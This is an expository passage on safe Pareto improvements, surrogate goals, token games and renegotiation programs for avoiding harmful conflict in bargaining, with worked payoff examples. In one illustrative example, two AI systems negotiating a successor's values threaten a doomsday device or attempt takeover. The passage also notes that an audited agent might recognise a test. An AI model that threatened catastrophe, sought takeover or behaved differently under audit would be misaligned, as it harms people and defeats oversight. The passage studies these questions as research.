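A token game can't help if two of the possible outcomes are Pareto-optimal and have different payoffs. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no one can gain without someone else losing, even through a lottery, so a safe improvement can't change its payoffs. Each player's formula *mv* + *b* must therefore leave two different values of *v* unchanged. This is only possible if *m* = 1 and *b* = 0, which leaves every other payoff unchanged too.

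The 2026 paper by Sauerberg and Oesterheld gives the players more options and derives new conditions. In the table, "possible" outcomes are those that remain after deleting dominated actions. The first two rows are for two-player games.

| What the players can commit to | When a token game can improve on the original |
|---|---|
| Actions and lotteries only | Always if no possible outcome is Pareto-optimal; never if two or more with different payoffs are; otherwise it depends on the payoffs |
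| Also burning their own money | If no possible outcome is Pareto-optimal, or if exactly one payoff pair is and it gives some player its best possible payoff, provided that player's payoff can vary |
| Also paying each other | If no possible outcome has the highest total payoff, or if all those that do give some player the same payoff, which is that player's best or worst, provided that player's payoff can vary |
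| Also selling a bet to an outsider | Unless all possible outcomes have the same total and no excluded outcome has a higher one |

(These conditions leave aside a simpler case, in which the players can agree on one outcome that is at least as good for everyone as all the possible ones.)

Surprisingly, burning money can make an improvement possible that a plain token game couldn't provide. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that whenever it does, only one player gains from signing. In one of their games, a Pareto-optimal outcome fixes the second player's formula, so an improvement can benefit only the first player. One possible outcome is worth 4 to the first player and 0 to the second, and the token game has to turn it into 5 and 0. The players cooperate to reach 5 and 5, and the second player burns its 5.

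Payments help in more games, including some with no dominated actions. In a lopsided game of Chicken, the first player gets 6 for winning and the second gets 5. A token game with payments can cut the first player's loss in a crash from 9 to 6 without changing any of the second player's payoffs. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players can pay each other any amount and that a payment is worth as much to the recipient as it costs the payer.

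The bet is the most powerful addition. The players promise always to carry out an outcome with the highest total payoff, whatever they announce. Payments then leave each player with exactly what the announced outcome would have given it, and any surplus goes to whoever holds a security the players sold beforehand. In ordinary Chicken, where a crash gives each player −9 and every other outcome totals 6, the security pays 6 − (−18) = 24 if both announce "dare". A buyer who thinks each player will independently announce "dare" one time in six should pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67. The players split this price whatever happens, and their average total rises from 5.33 to 6.

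This also solves the problem of the crash that nobody wants to enforce. Two players who both announce "dare" now owe 24 to a buyer who will sue for it. But selling the security must not affect play. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore require that the players make no other commitments before the sale, that the buyer can't influence them, and that they learn nothing about each other from the price, for instance because a third party holds the proceeds until the game ends. The buyer makes an ordinary bet and can lose money.

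These conditions give different results in the Demand Game. The payoffs (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) are all possible, Pareto-optimal and tied for the highest total, so the conditions in the first three rows of the table rule out any improvement. With an outside buyer, the countries could sell a security that pays 8 if both announce a military demand. If each does so a quarter of the time, the security is worth 0.5 and each country averages 1, the same as it would have averaged by altering its commission's goals.

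### How often the schemes help

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested most of these schemes on random games. They generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 actions, with every payoff drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The last column shows the gain in the two players' total payoff, counting every possible outcome of the original game as equally likely.

| Scheme | Games with a safe improvement | Games where only one player can gain | Average gain |
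|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a single outcome | 7.5% | 0% | 0.044 |
| Altered goals for representatives | 6.4% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Altered goals with payments | 12.1% | 0% | 0.053 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game with money burning | 10.6% | 2.6% | 0.049 |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 0.151 |

Payments make by far the largest difference, but in 71 percent of the games where they make a token game work, only one player can gain. They also make disagreement over which token game to use more common. In 8.4 percent of all games, both players could gain from a token game with payments but would prefer different ones, compared with 0.2 percent for altered goals without payments.

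The comparison makes token games look somewhat better than they should. The experiment leaves out a stronger form of delegation that Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe, in which representatives with altered goals play for tokens. This form can improve on any game with a possible outcome that isn't Pareto-optimal. Evenly drawn payoffs also don't much resemble those in threats, where one outcome is usually far worse for both sides than the others.

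### What one side can do alone

The example of the firm and its rival shows what the target gives up by relying on these promises. In their game, the rival either threatens or doesn't, and the firm's agent either concedes or refuses. If there is no threat, both sides get zero. If the rival threatens and the agent concedes, the firm loses $200 and the rival gains $200. Both outcomes are possible, Pareto-optimal and have the highest total payoff, so no token game can improve on this one, with or without burning and payments. The surrogate goal does succeed, because it changes what the agent wants to avoid.

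An outside buyer could help here too, by buying a security that pays $600 whenever the rival would otherwise have run the advertisements. The $600 is the combined cost of the advertisements, $500 to the firm and $100 to the rival. If everyone expects a threat and a 40 percent chance of refusal, the security is worth $240, and each side gets $120. The firm's average loss falls from $320 to $200, compared with $120 under a surrogate goal. The rival's average result rises from $80 to $200, so the firm would in effect be paying its rival an average of $200 per dispute.

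The rival would also have to sign the contract before making any threat. A firm often doesn't know who will threaten it, and a court may refuse to enforce a contract about how to settle an extortion attempt. A token game needs both parties to take part, whereas a target can adopt a surrogate goal on its own.

Disarmament and promises based on a revealed default have one-sided versions. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the two-robot story so that each robot also chooses between two projects. If both choose the same project, they get 2 and 4 or 4 and 2, depending on the project. The first side can promise not to steal and to choose the project it would have chosen as a thief. The second side then leaves access open, and the payoffs become 3 and 5 or 5 and 3. An observer can check for theft, but to check the whole promise, they also have to know which project the first side would have chosen as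 a thief.

For threats, a one-sided promise of this kind would be "I will answer a threat to burn money as I would have answered the advertisements". The three-step agent that Oesterheld and colleagues built from language models nearly makes this promise already. If the firm published the text from each step after each dispute, an outsider could check whether the agent had kept to its default. The firm might invent these texts, so the rival would need proof of which program had produced them.

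## Showing that demands have not hardened

A firm can fully keep such a promise and still leave its rival worse off. The promise ties the agent's answers to its default behaviour, but the firm chooses that default. If the firm expects refused threats to end in nothing worse than burned money, it has a reason to choose a tougher one.

This is a case of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks once something else absorbs the losses, as when a driver with full insurance stops locking the car. In the running example, a concession costs the firm $200 and the hostile advertisements would cost it $500. When the rival threatens to run the advertisements, each percentage point increase in the firm's refusal rate costs the firm an average of $3 per threat. When the rival threatens to burn money instead, each percentage point increase saves the firm an average of $2 per threat.

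The bargaining formula that Baumann uses supports the same conclusion. The $100 payment calculated earlier depends on the agent still bargaining as if it had $500 to lose. If the firm could get the agent to bargain on the firm's true loss from the burning, which is zero, the formula would give a negative payment, so the rival would get nothing.

Moral hazard also affects how much a party asks for. Suppose the firm and its rival have to divide a market worth $100, and a failure to agree means a price war that costs each of them $50. If the firm demands half, the talks break down 10 percent of the time. If it demands 60 percent, they break down 20 percent of the time. An SPI would replace the price war with a mock one that costs neither side anything. Assume that the rival accepts or refuses each demand just as it would have before. The average results are then:

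| Firm's demand | Firm, real price war | Rival, real price war | Firm, mock price war | Rival, mock price war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $40 | $40 | $45 | $45 |
| 60% | $38 | $22 | $48 | $32 |

The firm does best by demanding half when price wars are real, but 60 percent when they are mock. The rival then averages $32, down from $40 before the SPI, even though the two companies no longer fight real price wars.

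### Three conditions on demands

The Center on Long-Term Risk specifies what has to stay the same by distinguishing an SPI from the strategies to which the parties apply it. An SPI that changes no demands can still do harm if the parties apply it to strategies with inflated demands.

| Condition | Each party demands the same as | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Demand preservation | its original strategy demands | *d*(*f*(*p*)ᵢ) = *d*(*p*ᵢ) |
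| Participation independence | it would have if the others had not taken part | demand preservation, and *p*ᵢ = *p*ᵢᴾ |
| Foreknowledge independence | it would have if it had known beforehand that the others would not take part | demand preservation, and *p*ᵢ = *p*ᵢꟳ |

Here *p* is the set of original strategies, *f* is the SPI, and *d* is the demand a strategy makes. *p*ᵢᴾ is the strategy party *i* would have chosen if the others had kept to their original strategies, and *p*ᵢꟳ is the strategy it would have chosen if it had believed they would keep to them. The organisation calls these working definitions and isn't confident it will keep them. It also admits that "demand" has no fully precise meaning yet.

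In one of its examples of demand preservation, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50 percent share of those values. The other demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get that share. Under the SPI, they make the same demands, but if negotiations break down, both attempt a takeover without any doomsday device. Both systems settled on their demands before they considered SPIs, so neither demand has hardened. But the SPI would also preserve the 80 percent demand if the second system had originally planned to ask for 50 percent and raised its demand because it expected the SPI to prevent the device from being used.

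Participation independence and foreknowledge independence are meant to deal with this, and a party can satisfy one without the other. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, a party demands 60 percent whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50 percent had it known that the other side wouldn't. The firm in the table could easily do the same. If it must set its demand before learning whether the rival will join, 60 percent is the better choice whenever it thinks the chance of joining is above 40 percent. Its demand is then participation-independent, because it doesn't change with what the rival does, but not foreknowledge-independent, because it depends on what the firm expects the rival to do.

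### The case for each condition

Under participation independence, the firm makes the same demand whether or not the rival joins, so joining does not weaken the rival's bargaining position. If the firm always demands 60 percent, the rival averages $32 by joining and $22 by refusing, so it joins. If the firm instead demanded 60 percent from a rival that joined and half from one that refused, the rival would average $32 by joining and $40 by refusing. It would refuse, and the firm would average $40 instead of the $45 it could have had by demanding half in both cases. The firm therefore has its own reason to keep its demand the same, provided the rival can tell whether it does.

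The Center on Long-Term Risk says that some researchers consider foreknowledge independence important, but that the precise argument for it is less clear. It lists whether the condition is necessary as a research priority. The advantage it names applies when the other party never joins. If the firm demands 60 percent because it expects a mock price war, and the rival doesn't take part, real price wars become twice as likely. The firm loses $2 on average and the rival loses $18. A firm whose demands don't depend on its expectations can't cause this harm.

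Foreknowledge independence has a further advantage over participation independence if the rival can publicly bind itself never to join before the firm sets its demand. If the rival does so, the firm demands half and the rival averages $40, compared with the $32 it would get by joining a firm that demands 60 percent. Participation independence doesn't remove this reason to stay out, but foreknowledge independence does, because the firm would demand half in any case and the rival would get $45 by joining. If neither side can act before the other, the rival never has this option. Participation independence, the weaker condition, may then be enough to get the rival to join, though it might still prefer that the SPI had never been invented.

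### Why watching the negotiation is not enough

A rival that has joined sees what the firm demands of it, but not what the firm would have demanded otherwise. The firm's past behavior might help, but a change in it would be hard to detect. If a company hardened its agent by lowering its concession rate from 60 percent to 50 percent, a standard statistical test would need data from about 390 threats before the change and as many after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. Many other things would also have changed over that many disputes.

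Participation independence holds by construction in the model in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. The players submit their programs at the same moment, so neither can adjust its choice to whether the other has joined, and the renegotiation programs keep the demands of the default programs they contain. But each program has to read the other's source code exactly, check that it follows the right template and work out what its default would have done. The paper leaves relaxing these assumptions to future work. Even under them, foreknowledge independence doesn't follow, because a player that expects the other to renegotiate may submit a tougher default program.

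An auditor can run an AI agent more than once, which isn't possible with a human negotiator. The auditor could tell one copy that the rival has joined and another that it has refused, then compare their demands. The auditor could also tell a copy at the start that no rival will ever take part. These tests have the weaknesses of any audit, including the risk that the agent recognises them, but they do check both conditions for the agent.

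They don't test the firm's own decisions. Somebody at the firm chose the model, wrote its instructions and decided what it was allowed to concede, and the auditor can't rerun those decisions in a world without surrogate goals. The experiments of Oesterheld and colleagues take the baseline as given, so they don't test this either.

### Adopting the goal before setting demands

The order of the firm's steps may matter more than any test. Suppose the firm gives its agent the surrogate goal first and then lets the agent decide how much to demand. The agent is as averse to a mock price war as to a real one, so it counts either kind of breakdown as a loss of $50. Demanding half is then worth $40 to it and demanding 60 percent is worth $38, so it demands half. It would do the same whether or not it expected the rival to join, because both kinds of breakdown are equally bad for it. The agent therefore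 satisfies foreknowledge independence without having to imagine a different situation.

If the firm sets the demand first and adds the surrogate goal later, the person setting the demand has nothing at stake in a mock price war. That person compares $45 with $48 and asks for 60 percent. The Center on Long-Term Risk quotes Caspar Oesterheld's conclusion that an agent should adopt its surrogate goal before deciding on any other commitments.

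The Center on Long-Term Risk treats this as arguable and connects it to the dispute over foreknowledge independence. If the other side insists on that condition, surrogate goals are more likely to work only when they come before every other bargaining commitment. An AI developer that lets its systems lock in demands early could then inadvertently lose the chance to use surrogate goals.

This seems too pessimistic about some old commitments. A firm that fixed a demand before it had heard of surrogate goals took the full harm from conflict into account. The problem is demands that a firm set while expecting the surrogate goal to follow. But the other side may be unable to tell the two kinds of demand apart, and a firm that wanted to inflate its demands would say it had never heard of surrogate goals.

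### What a verified goal and full delegation leave open

This bears on whether a verified surrogate goal and full delegation could replace proof of what the firm would otherwise have demanded, a question the Center on Long-Term Risk leaves open.

They would prevent one kind of cheating. A firm that has truly given up control can't tell the agent to refuse more often now that refusing does the firm less harm, and the agent won't decide to do so on its own. But the firm made several decisions before it gave up control, and it could have made each of them with the surrogate goal in mind.

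One way a firm can harden its demands is through its choice of agent. Suppose it can buy a model that concedes to 60 percent of threats or one that concedes to 40 percent. Either will treat the burning of money exactly like hostile advertising. Without a surrogate goal, the firm prefers the softer model, because threats cost it an average of $320 each with that model and $380 with the tougher one. With a surrogate goal, the averages are $120 and $80, so the firm buys the tougher model. The rival's average gain per threat falls from $80 to $20. If the rival inspects the agent, it will still find that the surrogate goal is genuine and the delegation is complete.

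Training can have the same effect without anyone choosing it. A firm might train its agent on simulated negotiations and score it by the firm's profits. Burned money doesn't reduce those profits, so the training would reward the agent for refusing and might also gradually weaken the surrogate goal.

The firm can also change the situation without changing the agent. If it signs a long lease in the disputed market, leaving might cost it $600 instead of $200. A sincere agent will then refuse to leave, because leaving costs more than the $500 of harm it associates with the threat. A firm that still feared the advertisements would have thought harder before signing the lease.

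Delegation therefore has to start early enough to cover these decisions. An agent that already has the surrogate goal could choose the later models, training and leases itself, and would treat burned money as a harm when doing so. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists as an open question which bargaining decisions a developer would have to leave to such an agent. Delegating only the final negotiation seems too little, but most owners would not hand over the whole company for protection against threats.

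### Players who see the device coming

Vojtěch Kovařík, a co-author of the work on simulating other players, thinks this problem makes the usual framing of SPIs unrealistic. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives will play the altered game as they would have played the original. This assumption doesn't cover which representatives the principals send. Two parliaments that know a clash will end in speeches might appoint more aggressive commissions. Kovařík compares the usual framing to a fairy nobody has heard of, who turns up after the representatives have left and offers to replace bad outcomes with milder ones. Accepting her offer is safe because nobody could have prepared for it. He argues that an SPI can work fully as intended only if the players behave outside the negotiation as if SPIs didn't exist.

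His example is a merchant whose caravan has to pass some bandits. The bandits can rob it with weapons or, under an SPI, without them, and the caravan is supposed to respond to an unarmed robbery as it would to an armed one. The merchant decides in advance whether the caravan should give in or resist. The merchant's payoff comes first:

| | Bandits come armed | Bandits come unarmed |
|---|---|---|
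| **Caravan gives in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Caravan resists** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

Coming unarmed is better for the bandits whatever the merchant has ordered. The merchant can work this out, so he orders the caravan to resist. The bandits end up with −1, down from 3 before the SPI existed. The caravan has kept its word, since it would have resisted armed bandits too.

Kovařík points out that bandits who do badly might give up and become farmers, which is fine, but that the same could happen to rangers who charge travellers for keeping monsters off the road. If the rangers left, the caravan would stop running and both sides would be worse off than under the original arrangement.

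Demands can harden without anyone planning it. If merchants copy whichever orders have paid best, resistance will spread as long as more than half of the bandits come unarmed. A company that keeps replacing its AI agents with the ones that bring in the most money would also gradually come to bargain harder, without any record of a decision to do so.

Kovařík doesn't claim that SPIs always fail like this. If the two sides meet repeatedly, the bandits can threaten to go back to weapons if caravans start resisting, and this can keep both sides at 4. If the bandits can commit first, or the merchant can see what they intend, the bandits do better by keeping their weapons, so the SPI goes unused.

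The merchant could also go beyond promising to treat both kinds of robbery alike, and promise to work out what he would have ordered if all bandits came armed and to stick to that. The bandits would have good reason to insist on this stronger promise. Kovařík agrees that it would remove the problem, but doesn't see how people could make it. A world in which unarmed robbery had never been possible might differ in so many ways that there is no clear answer to what the merchant would have ordered. Kovařík finds the promise more realistic for very advanced AI systems.

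### Oesterheld's reply

Oesterheld says he always knew that the parties must keep many things the same, even when they would gain by changing them, and must convince each other that they have. The Center on Long-Term Risk quotes him as saying it would be a problem if he planned to hand his resources to an AI in 20 years and made many decisions differently until then because he knew he would use surrogate goals. But he thinks the requirement is more realistic than Kovařík does. An agent that changes its own goals immediately makes all its later decisions with the new goals, and a dispute isolated from the parties' other affairs leaves them little to adjust.

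He also describes an arrangement that people could use today. Two parties send lawyers to settle a dispute under an SPI. The parties agree by contract to pay each lawyer only in proportion to the score in the altered game, where a harmless breakdown still counts as a harmful one. Even if the lawyers know that a breakdown would hurt nobody, they still want to avoid one because it would reduce their pay.

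In the division of the market, a lawyer paid a tenth of the score would earn an average of $4.00 by demanding half and $3.80 by demanding 60 percent. The client would gain $3 from the tougher demand and might press for it, but the lawyer would have a reason to refuse. The rival can read the contract, so it doesn't have to guess what the lawyer would have done under other circumstances.

Oesterheld acknowledges that the weak point is the choice of lawyer. A lawyer who believes that demanding 60 percent leads to a breakdown only 15 percent of the time expects to earn $4.35 from it, and will make that demand without any encouragement. A client who finds such a lawyer gets the tougher demand while keeping the contract. Oesterheld answers that many clients would just use their usual lawyer, and he doubts that it is easy to tell how aggressive a lawyer will be. Kovařík suspects that people are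 better at picking aggressive lawyers than they realise. He accepts that the arrangement might work, especially for a one-off dispute, where nobody can learn from experience which lawyers get the best results.

Oesterheld's doubt is less reassuring for AI agents, because a firm can run candidate models through thousands of practice negotiations and measure how often each one gives in. But the firm can still do as in the lawyer example and keep the agent it already had. If it can prove that it was using the same model and instructions before it considered a surrogate goal, the rival has a baseline that the firm had no reason to inflate. Kovařík similarly mentions agents that commit to leaving their policy unchanged for a fixed period. This protection ends when the firm has to replace the model, and the rival then needs to know why the firm chose the new one.

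## Whether the other side has reason to take part

A rival that trusts the firm's demands still has to decide whether to join. By definition, an SPI leaves everyone at least as well off if everyone uses it. But each party has to choose without knowing what the others will do, and its willingness to join may change how the others bargain. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore asks separately when each party would prefer to take part, and lists three reasons a party might refuse an SPI that would benefit everyone.

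One risk is that another party will join and then bargain harder because a breakdown no longer hurts it. A party can guard against this by joining only if the others' demands are participation-independent, meaning that the others would have made the same demands if it had stayed out.

Another party may also stay out and bargain harder against anyone known to be willing to join. Participation independence doesn't help here, because that party never joined. Suppose the firm and its rival are dividing the $100 market. If both are moderate, each averages $40 with real price wars and $45 with mock ones. A rival that stays out might demand 60 percent from any firm that uses SPIs, which would leave the firm with $22. By declaring itself willing to join, the firm gains $5 if the rival joins and loses $18 if the rival stays out. The declaration pays only if the firm is more than 78 percent sure that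 the rival will join.

Finally, the parties may each insist on a different SPI. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. If the parties can't agree on an SPI, they end up in the conflict they were trying to avoid.

A surrogate goal requires less of the other side than most SPIs do. The rival takes part by threatening to burn money instead of to run advertisements, and it doesn't have to sign anything. All three problems matter more when both sides have to commit in advance.

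### Renegotiation programs

Researchers have studied these problems most closely for renegotiation programs. Each party submits a program that bargains on its behalf and can read the other party's program. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, the two AI systems are bargaining over a successor. System A's default program demands 50 percent, while system B's demands 80 percent and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses.

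Each system can put its default program inside a renegotiation program, which works like this:

1. It reads the other side's program. If that isn't a renegotiation program too, it simply runs its own default.
2. If it is, it works out what the two defaults would do to each other. Here the demands are incompatible, so B would trigger the device.
3. It proposes a replacement that is at least as good for both sides. Here both programs propose that each system attempts a takeover without any doomsday device.
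4. If the proposals match, it carries out its part of the replacement. If they don't, it does what its default would have done.

If the systems' demands had been compatible, the programs would have left the agreement alone.

Being willing to renegotiate seems to put System A at risk only if B's program treats A worse for it. If B doesn't renegotiate, or proposes a different replacement, A's program does what it would have done by default. If the proposals match, both sides are at least as well off as before.

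*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* proves this, assuming that each party is certain the other side won't punish renegotiation. This means that if the two programs don't end up renegotiating, the other side's program responds to a renegotiation program exactly as it would have responded to the planned program inside it. A party that is certain of this expects to do at least as well by putting its planned program inside a renegotiation program as by using the planned program alone. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé consider the belief plausible because the planned program and its renegotiation version treat a party that doesn't renegotiate the same way, so that party has nothing to punish.

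The proof shows only that renegotiating is at least as good as not renegotiating. To conclude that parties will renegotiate, the paper also assumes that they do so when they expect the same result either way. Even a little extra work to write or check the programs could therefore deter a party that thinks the other side is unlikely to renegotiate.

### Disagreeing about the replacement

Two parties that both use renegotiation programs can still fight if they propose different replacements. How likely this is depends on which replacements are available.

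Suppose talks between the firm and its rival have failed, and a price war would cost each of them $50. If they can replace the war with any division of the $100 market, each will be tempted to propose taking all of it. Compared with a price war, the firm gains $150 if its own proposal prevails and $50 if it accepts the rival's. It therefore does better to insist whenever it thinks the chance of the rival giving way is more than one in three. The two are back to the original bargaining problem, with the same sums at stake.

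Now suppose the only available replacements are two mock price wars. One leaves the firm $5 ahead and the rival $5 behind, and the other does the reverse. Compared with the conflict, the firm gains $55 from the first and $45 from the second, so it should insist on the first only if it is more than 82 percent sure that the rival will give way. Choosing an SPI is easier than the original problem when the available replacements differ much less from each other than they do from the conflict.

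Surrogate goals are often in this more favourable position. When the firm refuses a threat and the rival carries it out by burning money, the firm avoids $500 of harm, however much the rival burns. They may still disagree about whether the rival should have to burn the full $100 or somewhat less. The firm has some reason to resist a lower amount, since cheaper threats strengthen the rival's position, but it would be foolish to lose the whole arrangement over the difference. The two countries disputing the desert have even less to argue about, because the instructions their parliaments consider contain only one harmless kind of clash.

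Oesterheld and Conitzer briefly suggest that a party could go along with whatever SPI the other side demands, provided that no further safe improvement on it is possible. This prevents a mismatch when one side is insistent and the other is compliant. But it can hurt the compliant party when the parties can choose any division. A rival that knows the firm will let it have the whole $100 after a breakdown has an incentive to make the talks break down. The compliant party therefore needs some limit on what it will accept.

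### A guaranteed minimum

The main result in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* gives such a limit. In the paper's model, the parties know every payoff but submit their programs simultaneously, so they may predict each other incorrectly. Each party picks the best program given its beliefs about which programs the other might use, a situation called subjective equilibrium.

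Being able to read each other's programs doesn't by itself prevent a breakdown. In the paper's Scheduling Game, two AI assistants each choose a time slot, and the people they represent meet only if the choices match:

| | Second picks slot 1 | Second picks slot 2 | Second picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First picks slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **First picks slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
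| **First picks slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the first side thinks the second side's program will probably pick slot 2 unless it faces a program that always picks slot 1, in which case it will pick slot 1 too. The first side's best choice is then a program that always picks slot 1. If the second side has the corresponding belief about the first, it submits a program that always picks slot 2. The programs then pick different slots and the meeting never happens, even though both sides chose sensibly given their beliefs.

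The guarantee uses a benchmark called the Pareto meet minimum, which is the lowest payoff each party gets in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the Scheduling Game, meetings in slots 1 and 2 are Pareto-optimal, and each side gets 1 from the slot it likes less, so the minimum is 1 for each side, the same as meeting in slot 3. In the divided market, every full division of the $100 is Pareto-optimal, including those that give one side everything, so the minimum is $0 each, compared with −$50 each in a price war.

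DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that, under certain beliefs, each party does at least as well by extending the program it had planned to use so that it renegotiates at least to this minimum. If every party does this, none ends up below its minimum, so none does worse than if it had given in completely. The researchers credit Matthew Rabin with a similar guarantee in 1991 for players who know each other's strategies, but their own result allows players to be wrong about those strategies.

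Their programs exchange sets of acceptable replacements instead of single proposals. After talks fail, the firm might accept any outcome that beats a price war for both sides and leaves the rival with at most $40. The rival might accept any such outcome that leaves the firm with at most $40. Neither would accept the 60–40 division that the other wants, but their sets overlap. The best outcome in both sets gives each side $40 and wastes $20, perhaps because both leave part of the market unserved. A selection rule fixed in advance picks that outcome.

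If both sides are as greedy as possible, each accepts only outcomes that leave the other with no more than $0. Both still accept the outcome in which each gets nothing. They waste the whole $100, but each is $50 better off than in a price war.

A greedy firm has reason to include that outcome because it gives the rival no more than the rival could have had by conceding the entire market. The rival should therefore have no reason to hold out for it. But if the rival could count on a more generous fallback, such as $45 after a breakdown, it would turn down any smaller offer and remove the firm's favourite outcomes from its own set.

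The sets also have to depend on the other side's program. Suppose the two sets would otherwise lead to a replacement worth $30 to the firm and −$10 to the rival. If the firm's set always included the outcome worth $0 to both, the selection rule might pick that instead, and the firm would lose $30. The firm's program therefore computes the replacement it would get without the extension, and adds only outcomes that give the firm at least $30 and raise the rival to $0.

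A selection rule doesn't bring back the original dispute, because a party that dislikes the rule can shape its set to get the same result it would have had under another one. The parties just have to use the same rule, much as they have to use the same programming language. The proof also requires that if the added outcomes are all at least as good for everyone as the previous choice, the new choice is no worse for anyone.

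In general, the guaranteed minimum can't be any higher. The paper proves that wherever the parties' interests conflict, they can hold beliefs that lead them to choose sensibly and still do no better than that minimum. For example, a firm that is almost certain its rival will settle for nothing may see no reason to offer anything.

The minimum is therefore most valuable when conflict is much worse than surrender, as with the doomsday device. It is less useful to the firm facing hostile advertisements. In that case, Pareto-optimal outcomes range from no threat to the firm leaving the market, so the minimum is −$200 for the firm and $0 for the rival. If the parties replaced every refused threat with exactly that outcome, the firm's average loss would fall from $320 to $200, and the rival's average gain would rise from $80 to $120. With a surrogate goal, the firm's average loss would be only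 $120, and the rival's average gain would stay at $80.

### Where the proof may not apply

The theorem requires each party to be certain of two things about punishment. The first is that a program that never renegotiates will not treat the party differently for being willing to renegotiate. The second is that if the party adds the fallback outcomes to its set, the other side will at most respond by adding some of the same outcomes to its own. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two objections to these beliefs.

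James Faville and Lukas Finnveden point out that parties might base their demands on crude information, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all. A party might do this deliberately because it worries that the other side would exploit demands that adjust to every detail of its program. A rival that does this might demand 60 percent from all firms that use SPIs, without checking whether they are any softer than before. This would harm the firms but still serve a purpose for the rival, so such punishment can't be ruled out as irrational.

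Finnveden's other objection is that the extended programs offer the fallback to anyone who uses the right kind of renegotiation program, however aggressively that program bargains. Suppose the rival can either settle for a certain $40 or insist on $70. If a price war follows when the firm refuses, insisting is worthwhile only if the rival is more than 75 percent sure that the firm will accept. With the fallback, the rival gets $0 after a refusal, and the threshold drops to 57 percent.

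This shows a weakness in the intuition behind the minimum. The rival could have had $0 by conceding the whole market, but would have given up its chance of $70. An unconditional fallback lets it keep that chance and still avoid the price war.

An obvious repair is to withdraw the fallback from a rival that bargains harder because of it. The rival would then lose the protection that made hard bargaining attractive. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this should be straightforward but hasn't yet formally confirmed that it works. The theorem holds on its stated assumptions, but until someone confirms the repair, one of those assumptions is hard to defend for the programs in the paper.

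The timing of commitments is another difficulty. In the model, everyone chooses a program at once, so nobody can influence anyone else's choice. In practice, a party might announce a demand early and hope that the others adapt to it. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé add that if one party moves first, its decision to renegotiate might reveal private information to the other. For example, the other party may infer from its apparent eagerness to avoid a fight that it expects to lose.

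The Center on Long-Term Risk says that in unpublished work the core of the argument doesn't seem to need simultaneous choices, but that this needs a more precise check. It also raises the more speculative possibility that advanced AI systems could respond both to a commitment and to the beliefs and approach to decision-making that produced it. A system could then treat two identical programs differently because their owners had chosen them for different reasons.

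The programs also need exact knowledge of what the other side would have done in other circumstances, and tests of a language model can't provide that knowledge.

Finally, the parties have to know each other's payoffs, or they can't work out the minimum. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé think programs that disclose private information under agreed conditions could relax this requirement. For now, the theorem doesn't apply when the target is unsure how much a threat would reduce the threatener's payoff.

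### Why this improvement and not another strategy?

Even if everyone is willing to join, a party may wonder why it should use an SPI instead of doing something else. Caspar Oesterheld raised this problem in *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and the Center on Long-Term Risk explains it using his earlier framework with Conitzer. In that framework, an SPI improves the outcome for every way the representatives might play the original game. But this only compares playing a particular way with the SPI to playing the same way without it, so it doesn't show that the SPI beats strategies that were never among the defaults.

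If the two countries' commissions randomise, each country averages 0.75 by default and 1 under the joint instructions. But one parliament might be able to order its army to march whatever happens, and to announce this before the other parliament acts. If the other country believes the announcement and backs down, the first country gets 2. The first parliament has no reason to give up that chance just because the joint instructions are better than the default.

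The firm faces a similar choice, because it would gain more from a believable commitment never to give in than from its surrogate goal. The harm to the rival gives the firm a reason to avoid such a commitment only if the rival can resist the commitment or punish the firm for it.

One way to close the gap is to find an SPI that improves on any strategy, so that no default has a special status. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes the work on renegotiation programs as an attempt to do this. Someone who thinks of a cleverer strategy can put it inside a renegotiation program too.

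The firm can commit never to give in and also have a surrogate goal, with its agent refusing both kinds of threat equally. If the rival believes both claims, it has no reason to threaten anything. If the rival makes a threat anyway, perhaps to build a reputation for toughness, it will burn money instead of running advertisements, and the firm will avoid $500 of harm.

The parliament has a harder time. It could order its army to march but agree to replace any war with the harmless clash of leaders. If the other country would have marched too, both are better off. But the other country was going to back down because it feared a war worth −3. A clash of leaders is worth 1 to it and backing down 0, so it would rather clash. The first country then gets 1 instead of 2. To avoid this, the other country has to keep treating the clash as a war. The altered scores are meant to make it do so, and the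 beliefs about punishment serve the same purpose in the model of program games.

Oesterheld also discusses an answer he calls decision factorization, which the Center on Long-Term Risk links to his advice that an agent should adopt its surrogate goal before it decides on other commitments. With the decision split this way, the firm can ask whether it would be better off with the goal than without it, whatever it later commits to, and doesn't have to compare the goal with every possible strategy.

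With the figures for the firm and its rival, the answer is yes. The goal cuts the firm's average loss by $200 if the agent gives in to 60 percent of threats, and by $300 if it gives in to 40 percent. If the agent never gives in and the rival believes this, the loss is zero with or without the goal. The firm never does worse by adopting the goal, at least if doing so doesn't attract extra threats.

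However, this doesn't show that splitting the decision is the firm's best strategy. In the divided market, a firm that adopts the surrogate goal before setting its demand asks for half and averages $45, while a firm that chooses both together asks for 60 percent and averages $48 if the rival joins.

Deciding in stages benefits the firm only if the rival responds to how the firm decides. For example, a rival that expected an inflated demand might bind itself in advance to stay out, which would leave the firm with $40. To avoid that, the firm would accept $45 and let the rival verify that the firm's agent had the surrogate goal before anyone set the demand. If the rival can't verify this, it has no reason to treat the firm any better for deciding in stages, and the firm gives up $3 without getting anything in return.

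## How a surrogate goal can make matters worse

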